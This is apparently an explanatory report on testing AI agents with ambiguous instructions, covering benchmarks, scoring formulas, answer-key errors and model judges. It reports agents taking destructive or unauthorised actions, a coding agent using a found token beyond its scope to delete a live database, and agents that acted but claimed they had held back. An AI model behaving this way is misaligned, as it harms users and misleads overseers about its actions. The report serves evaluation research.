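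GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8 per cent of cases, compared with 3.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The rate of destructive actions was 2.9 per cent for Sol and zero for Astra. When the models received a policy on when to ask for approval, the overall rates fell to 8.0 per cent for Sol and 3.0 per cent for Astra, so the instructions given to a model can prevent much of the harm. But the rates combine several causes of harm, and OpenAI doesn't say how often a model chose the wrong one of two similar resources, so they don't show how Astra would score on UnderSpecBench.

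### Making sure that doing nothing doesn't win

With the weights in the table above, an agent that never acted would have an average loss of 1.0, lower than any of the five systems. That ranking is partly fair, because acting without approval when the target is unclear should be penalized. But it also shows a flaw in the weights, since ignoring a clear instruction is penalized no more than asking about a vague one. Testers can increase the penalty for leaving a clear task undone, or require the agent to do well on both kinds of instruction.

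*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in which one version is sound and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as an ambiguous request or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound version and explicitly declines or asks about the other. An agent that always acts or never acts scores zero.

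The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4. But Gemini completed more of the sound tasks (90.5 per cent, against 76.5 for Opus), while Opus held back on more of the others (79.0 per cent, against 65.4 for Gemini). Opus is probably the better choice if wrong actions would do serious harm. On the pairs with an ambiguous action, the models' scores ranged from 19.2 to 53.3 per cent.

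Liu and colleagues also separated what the agent did from what it told the user. These are the combined results for the tasks on which the agent should have held back:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Declined or asked, and took no critical action | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action, but didn't say that anything was wrong | 17.8% |
| Went ahead as if nothing was wrong | 19.7% |
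| Went ahead, then said that it had held back | 2.6% |

The agents in the second row failed the test but did no damage. The last row covers few cases, but they are the most worrying because the user has no reason to check for damage. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

As in UnderSpecBench, agents showed little extra caution when a task would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5 per cent of these tasks, compared with 61.8 per cent of tasks that only asked for information.

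### When an agent is too weak to do damage

An agent may avoid acting on the wrong object only because it can't finish what it starts. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that operate a desktop computer and recorded separately whether each model decided on an unwanted action and whether it carried the action out. Of the 90 tasks, 30 involved ambiguous or incomplete requests. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files.

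On these 30 tasks, the models decided to act on an unjustified assumption in 74.0 per cent of cases on average, and fully carried out the action in 42.6 per cent. Four of the models show why both figures matter:

| Model | Decided on an unwanted action | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 76.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 56.7% | 46.7% |

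Llama made bad decisions more often than Opus but did much less damage, because it usually failed to carry them out. A version of Llama with better control of the mouse could therefore be more dangerous. A before-and-after comparison would miss this risk because it records only what changed.

The 74 per cent figure comes from tasks that Shayegani and colleagues refined through trial runs until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour, so it does not estimate how often agents make assumptions in ordinary use. Each model attempted only 30 of these tasks, so one task changes a model's rate by 3.3 percentage points. A language model judged the results and agreed with human annotators on 93.75 per cent of judgements in a sample of 48 runs, though all 48 came from GPT-4.1. The nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier. An agent could also have resolved some of the ambiguity by opening both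 scripts before running either.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent had been working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider, but that storage held the live database.

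The agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also let the agent delete storage. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* reports that when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is plausible, but models can produce plausible explanations for things they did for other reasons, so the logs are better evidence of what happened.

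Ji and colleagues cite the incident as an example of an instruction that failed to limit the agent to staging. The incident fits their wrong-target measure better than the idea of an ambiguous instruction. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so it had no phrase to misread, and Crane says the project's settings included explicit safety rules. A token that worked only in staging would have helped, but a clearer description of the task might not have.

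The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), and some rental businesses couldn't find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars. Railway later recovered the data, so comparing the database before the deletion and after the recovery might show no loss. A tester therefore also has to record how long the damage lasted and who it affected.

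Railway has since made the same mistake easier to undo. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that people using Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent had sent its command directly to a service that deleted storage at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay there too. An agent that made the same wrong guess today would still choose the wrong object, but a tester could reasonably assign the error a much smaller loss.

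## Separating the agent's errors from those of the instruction, the answer key and the judge

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and in 30 of them the speaker is equally likely to have meant either of two objects. An agent understands every phrase, never drops anything and guesses whenever two objects fit. If only the recorded target counts as correct, the agent should pass the 70 clear tasks and about 15 of the others, for a score of about 85. It scores 100 if either object counts.

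An agent that doesn't ask questions can expect at most 85 against the recorded targets, because nothing in the 30 ambiguous tasks favours either object. The missing 15 points therefore don't show that the agent misunderstood anything. The score also varies with luck, falling between 80 and 90 about 96 per cent of the time, so two equally good agents can easily finish several points apart.

A tester can work out this ceiling for any test. For each task, take the probability of the likeliest candidate, given everything the agent can see and hear, then average over the N tasks:

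ceiling = Σ max P(candidate) / N

If ten of the 30 ambiguous tasks had three equally likely candidates instead of two, the ceiling would fall to 83.3. If all 30 had two candidates and one always had a probability of 0.6, as the plain blue block does in Frank and Goodman's model, the ceiling would rise to 88. In the original example, an agent that guessed would get 25 or more of the 30 ambiguous tasks right in only about one in 6,000 tests. A tester who sees that result should check whether something reveals the target, such as its position on the table.

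The clearest report gives both scores and lists the ambiguous tasks separately:

| Tasks | Passed, recorded target only | Passed, any candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 clear | 70 | 70 |
| 30 ambiguous | 15 | 30 |
| All 100 | 85 | 100 |

Let R be the share of runs that pass against the recorded target and A the share that pass if any candidate counts. Then

1 − R = (1 − A) + (A − R)

Here 1 − A is the share of runs that failed under every accepted reading, and A − R is the share in which the agent completed the task with a candidate the speaker didn't mean. Another agent that understands just as well but drops one object in ten should score 76.5 against recorded targets and 90 if any candidate counts. Of the 23.5 points it loses, 10 come from runs in which it dropped an object and 13.5 from runs in which it successfully moved the wrong one. A perfect gripper would raise its score by only 8.5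 points, to 85, because some of the objects it dropped were the wrong ones anyway. Gaining the other 15 points would require clearer instructions or a chance to ask.

A combined score also depends on how many ambiguous tasks the tester included. With 60 of them instead of 30, the agent that never drops anything would score 70, although its abilities would be the same.

### Running the same task with clearer wording

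A tester can measure how much the wording hurts an agent's performance by running each task twice, once with the original instruction and once with a clearer one. The scene, the target and the scoring stay the same, as they did in AM-BENCH's matched runs. If the agent fails when told "the blue block" but succeeds when told "the striped block", the wording probably caused the failure.

Because the tasks are paired, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at tasks whose result changed. Let b be the number that went from fail to pass and c the number that went from pass to fail. The test statistic is

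χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Suppose clearer wording fixes eight tasks and breaks none. Then χ² is 64/8, or 8, which is good evidence of an improvement. If it fixes 20 and breaks 12, the net gain is still eight tasks, but χ² is 64/32, or 2, and luck could easily explain it.

Some results will change even if the wording doesn't. An agent that guesses afresh each time should get different results on about half of the 30 ambiguous tasks when the tester repeats the test. The tester can measure this effect by running the original wording twice.

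More runs of each task also show how consistent the agent is. Pass^k estimates the probability that an agent succeeds in k runs out of k. If it succeeds in c of n runs of a task, that task contributes

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and Pass^k is the average over all tasks. (This c counts successful runs, unlike the c in McNemar's test.) An agent that passes two runs out of three gets 2/3 towards Pass^1, 1/3 towards Pass^2 and nothing towards Pass^3.

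Ambiguity can look like unreliability on this measure. An agent that guesses afresh in every run has a 1/8 chance of getting an ambiguous task right three times in a row, so its Pass^3 on the 100 tasks is about 74 per cent. An agent that always picks the left-hand object scores 85 per cent if the target is on the left in half of the ambiguous tasks. The second agent looks more reliable even though it is no better at working out what the speaker meant.

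### What clearer wording did for computer-use agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, made this comparison on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing documents and changing settings. They ran each version of 361 tasks three times. The table gives success rates as percentages, and the last column gives the net gain in tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

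| Model | Pass^1, original | Pass^1, clarified | Pass^3, original | Pass^3, clarified | Net gain in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 73.1 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 9 |

GPT-5's rates imply a net gain of 44 tasks, not 48, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The net gains for GPT-5 and Claude were significant on McNemar's test, but Kimi's was not. Kimi did succeed in significantly more runs per task. A test that counts only tasks where every run succeeded can miss that kind of improvement.

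Even with clearer instructions, GPT-5 failed almost a third of its runs, and some of its results still varied from run to run. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed details of the screen such as the wallpaper, cursor size and position of the dock, the number of tasks Claude solved in every run fell by a net 20. That is nearly as many as it gained from the clearer instructions, so a paired test has to keep even irrelevant parts of the scene the same.

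In another experiment, agents that failed could try again up to five times. Some learned only that they had failed, while a simulated user also told others what was wrong. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5 per cent of runs without an explanation and 73.0 per cent with one. For Kimi, the figures were 62.3 and 72.7 per cent, and for Claude 73.2 and 77.4. Both groups had the same number of extra tries, so the explanations must have helped.

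### How much the rewrites gave away

The clarified instructions did more than explain what the user meant. GPT-5 wrote them after reading the scoring scripts and was told to add only details that the scripts checked. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then looked for tasks whose success rate had changed sharply and corrected 25 rewrites by hand, 20 that had made the task impossible and 5 that had made it trivial. In one of those five, the agent had to find the forum discussion with the most replies, but the instruction included its web address.

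Some of the rewrites they kept also made the task easier. One task originally asked the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, using Google Scholar. The rewrite listed the columns to fill in, which was a fair clarification, but it also gave the address of LeCun's profile. The success rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Part of that gain may have come from letting agents skip the search, where they had sometimes got stuck.

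In another task, the user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but a faulty scoring script accepted exactly three. The rewritten instruction asked for three, and the agents went from succeeding in none of three runs to succeeding in all three. The original instruction clearly asked for five, so the error was in the answer key, but the paired test counts the improvement as a gain from clarification.

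The simulated user's explanations had the same problem. When told to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", Claude turned off the setting that controls dimming, but the script checked how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The simulated user then told Claude which system setting to change and to what value. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues present this as an ambiguous name, but here too the answer key seems more at fault than the instruction. A better example of ambiguity is their request to add a "note" to a slide, which could mean a comment or the speaker's notes.

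These cases don't explain the whole improvement, since many instructions did leave out file names or formats that a user might care about. But the 10.5-point gain for GPT-5 combines the effects of clearer requests, extra hints and corrections for bad scoring, so it is best read as the gain from telling the agent what the script checks.

A tester can separate these effects by asking someone who knows the target, but not the scoring script, to write the clarification. The same person can also rewrite some instructions that were already clear, for comparison. If the success rate rises by 12 points on the ambiguous tasks and 5 on the clear ones, the extra detail probably made all the tasks easier, and only about 7 of the 12 points come from removing the ambiguity.

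### Shorter instructions that should still be clear

The opposite experiment shortens an instruction without making it ambiguous. If agents still do worse, they were relying on words that a person wouldn't need, and some of the benefit of a longer instruction doesn't come from identifying the target.

In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 1,303 pairs of household instructions for a simulated robot. In a typical pair, "heat up the bread with the microwave" is shortened to "heat the bread". Three annotators checked each pair independently, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed that the short version had the same purpose and was still unambiguous in its scene.

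All six systems did worse with the short versions, and success fell by 8.0 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 49.1 to 39.5 per cent, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 43.5 to 28.4 per cent. On a real robot arm, Qu and colleagues ran 27 pairs of instructions five times each, and success fell from 77.8 to 45.9 per cent. These are older models, so the figures may not hold for the best agents of late 2026.

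The comparison is fair only if the scoring drops every requirement that the short instruction drops. Two failures that Qu and colleagues describe suggest that the scoring may not do this. In one, "Wash the cabbage in the sink" became "Wash the cabbage", and the robot chose the tap instead of the sink. They call the outcome superficially correct but count the process as wrong, although the short instruction doesn't specify where to wash the cabbage. In the other, "put it on the counter by the sink" became "place it by the sink", and they fault the robot for placing a tomato imprecisely. If the tomato landed near the sink but off the counter, the robot followed the short instruction.

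The paper acknowledges that removing spatial details allows more outcomes. The answer key should therefore accept more outcomes, or agents will be marked wrong for not meeting requirements they were never given. Success on these pairs fell from 39.5 to 21.0 per cent, and it is hard to know how much of the drop is the agents' fault.

Words in an instruction can also help the agent without changing what it has to do. If "take the cup from the fridge" is shortened to "take the cup", the robot must still fetch the same cup, assuming there is only one, but it now has to look for it. Success on pairs of this type fell from 61.9 to 47.7 per cent. Some of that drop may reflect the harder search rather than a failure to understand the instruction.

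But strict scoring can't explain the whole drop in success. GPT-4o produced an empty or unusable plan more often with the short instructions (18.9 per cent, up from 10.3), and a robot without a plan fails under any answer key. Qu and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B an extra prompt telling it to concentrate on the target object and its final state. Its success rose from 28.4 to about 35.5 per cent on short instructions and fell from 43.5 to 40.0 per cent on full ones. Since only the prompt had changed, at least 7 points of the original drop came from how the model handled short instructions.

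So VagueBench probably shows that agents rely on unnecessary detail, but its figures are upper estimates of how much they do. A cleaner control would include only pairs in which both versions require exactly the same final state and the omitted words wouldn't have helped the agent find anything.

### Errors in the answer key

A program that builds its own scenes can guarantee a single target, as ReaSCAN does. With photographs, the answer key depends on people, who make mistakes. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) checked three widely used datasets in which a model reads a description and draws a box around the object.

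| Dataset | Share with an error | Faulty descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO+ | 24% | 5,201 of 21,373 |
| RefCOCO | 14% | 3,054 of 21,586 |
| RefCOCOg | 5% | 675 of 14,498 |

The errors include descriptions that fit several objects, descriptions that fit nothing or don't fit the recorded object, misplaced boxes, and typos. Mao and colleagues checked RefCOCOg by having a second person click on the described object, so at least some errors got past that check.

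A benchmark's error rate can be much larger than its effect on scores. In RefCOCO+, 24 per cent of the items are faulty, but when Chen and colleagues removed them, the accuracy of one model, CogVLM-Grounding, rose only from 88.6 to 91.4 per cent. The model must therefore have matched the recorded answer on about 80 per cent of the faulty items. The same calculation for the other models gives between 68 and 80 per cent.

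There are several likely reasons. A typing mistake may not hide the meaning, and a box drawn slightly wrong can still overlap the model's box enough to count. If a description fits two objects, a guess will often be right. A model trained on the same dataset may also have learned its annotators' habits. Cleaning raised every score by 1.6 to 3.1 points but did not change the models' ranking on any of the three datasets.

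Chen and colleagues published the cleaned versions and a new benchmark, Ref-L4, with 45,341 longer, human-reviewed descriptions. Researchers still use the originals. Wu, Bolucu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs*, tested a new system on them and used the 2024 error rates to explain its failures. On RefCOCO+, they attributed 12.2 points to objects the system failed to detect, 24 to labelling errors and 6.4 to the language model misinterpreting the description.

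These add up to 42.6 points, which is the system's whole failure rate, so the calculation seems to assume that the system failed on every faulty item. If it instead matched the recorded answer on 68 per cent of them, as the weakest model in the earlier audit did, labelling errors would account for only about 8 points and misinterpretation for about 23. The system is less accurate than the models in that audit, so it may have matched fewer, but the estimate of 6.4 points for misinterpretation is probably still far too low. Attributing too many failures to the answer key has made the agent look better than it is. Running the system on the cleaned dataset would test this directly.

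It is also better to count wrong labels and ambiguous items separately. *RePOPE* (2025) does this for POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object appears in a picture. Of the questions labelled "yes", it found that 9.3 per cent had the wrong label and 13.8 per cent had no clear answer. For those labelled "no", the figures were 1.7 and 4.3 per cent. A tester can correct a wrong label, but an ambiguous item has no single correct label. *RePOPE* leaves the ambiguous items out of the benchmark, but reporting results on them separately would show how the agent handles them.

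Auditors of an answer key should check passes as well as failures. Suppose the key is wrong on ten tasks, and an agent fails eight of them with the right answer and passes two with the wrong one. An auditor who checks only the failures will raise the score by 8 points, when the proper correction is 6. Auditors should also give their own answer before they see the recorded one, or they may talk themselves into accepting it.

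### What a judge can and cannot see

When a program can't check the result, testers often ask a person or a language model to judge it. Suppose a judge reads "Put the blue block next to the red one" and sees a picture of the plain blue block beside the red one. Every careful judge would pass the run. They would be right about literal success, but the speaker meant the striped block, and the judges couldn't have known that from the instruction and the picture.

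Agreement between judges doesn't reveal this problem if they all have the same information. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, three experts judged 100 runs using the same instructions, success criteria and database changes as the model judge. This is a sensible way to test whether the model judges as well as an expert, but if the criteria had left out something the user wanted, both the experts and the model would have missed it.

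A high percentage can also hide a useless judge. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the 100-task example, a judge that sees only the instruction and the final state passes every run, but only 85 runs pass when checked against the recorded targets. The judge agrees with the record 85 per cent of the time, as would someone who passed every run without looking. The expected agreement, pₑ, is therefore also 0.85, so kappa is 0.

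### How often model judges agree with people

In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues tested agents on 300 tasks on live websites and built a model judge called WebJudge. It lists a task's key requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and uses these and the record of the agent's actions to decide whether the agent completed the task. It ignores the agent's final message because agents sometimes claim things that didn't happen.

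A judge that makes mistakes in both directions can give a fairly accurate average success rate over many runs and still be unreliable about any one of them. WebJudge agreed with people on about 85 per cent of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 points on average. The gap in success rates is smaller than the rate of disagreement because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, the judge and the human annotators disagreed about individual requirements 148 times, with the judge too lenient in 79 cases and too strict in 69.

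A judge's errors on ambiguous references don't cancel out in this way. A judge that doesn't have the recorded target passes every run in which the agent chose another candidate, so all of these errors raise the score. WebJudge's results don't show how large the effect is, because Xue and colleagues removed tasks with several possible interpretations before they began.

Newer studies give a range of figures. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model judge with a scoring program on 120 desktop tasks. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested three judges on agents that operate graphical interfaces, and *iPrefBench* (2026) tested one judge on phone tasks that depend on the user's preferences.

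| Study | Judge | Agreement with people | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | WebJudge | About 85% | Requirements it infers from the task description |
| *OpenComputer* | Language model | 79% | A written checklist |
| *OpenComputer* | Scoring program | 94% | The same checklist |
| *EVIDENT* | Three language models | 88–92% | Task success, and whether evidence supports it |
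| *iPrefBench* | Language model | 97% | Written criteria, including the user's preferences |

The rows cover different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the judges. The two *OpenComputer* rows are comparable, though, because both methods scored the same runs. The program did better mainly because it could inspect the application's state directly, while the model had evidence of only part of what had happened, such as a few lines of a long terminal log. The model's judgements matched people's on 92.2 per cent of checklist items but only 79 per cent of whole tasks, because one wrong item can change the verdict on a task.

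In *iPrefBench*, the model judge agreed with people on whole tasks with a kappa of 0.94, based on 100 runs. Both worked from the written criteria, so the result shows that a model can accurately apply a record of what the user wants, but not that it could work out those preferences from the instruction.

People don't always agree with each other either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88.4 per cent of runs before discussing their disagreements. *Emergence WebVoyager*, which rewrote the rules of an older web benchmark after an audit found ambiguous tasks, reports 95.9 per cent agreement between annotators. The tasks were different, so clearer rules may not explain the whole gap. If annotators agree with each other on only about 88 per cent of runs, a judge that agrees with them equally often may be about as good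 as another annotator.

Using a larger model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. In *iOSWorld*, larger judges agreed with people no better than the original judge did, and GPT-5.4 did worse because it rejected too many successful runs. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the leaderboard for the web tasks used by Xue and colleagues, ranks automatic and human evaluations separately so readers can see which kind of judge produced a score.

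### The record a judge needs

To check whether the agent did what was meant, a judge needs to know which object was the target, as well as its description. An answer key that lists only "the blue block" is as ambiguous as the instruction. The identifier that the tester saved before the run specifies which block was meant. If the speaker would accept any blue block, the tester should record that.

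The judge also needs to know what changed during the run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that OSWorld scores only the computer's final state. The judge should therefore get the before-and-after comparison and the log that a tester uses to count wrong-object actions. If the agent asked a question, the judge needs the answer too, because the speaker may have changed the target.

A tester who wants both scores should ask the judge for two verdicts. The judge first decides whether the result fits the words of the instruction, without seeing the record, because knowing the target could bias this verdict. The tester then reveals the target, and the judge decides whether the agent acted on it.

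Before relying on a judge, the tester should try it on runs with known results, including plenty in which the agent chose the wrong candidate. If the agent chose wrongly in only 5 of 100 runs, a judge that passes all five can still be right 95 per cent of the time. With 50 such runs, the tester can measure how often the judge misses the mistake.
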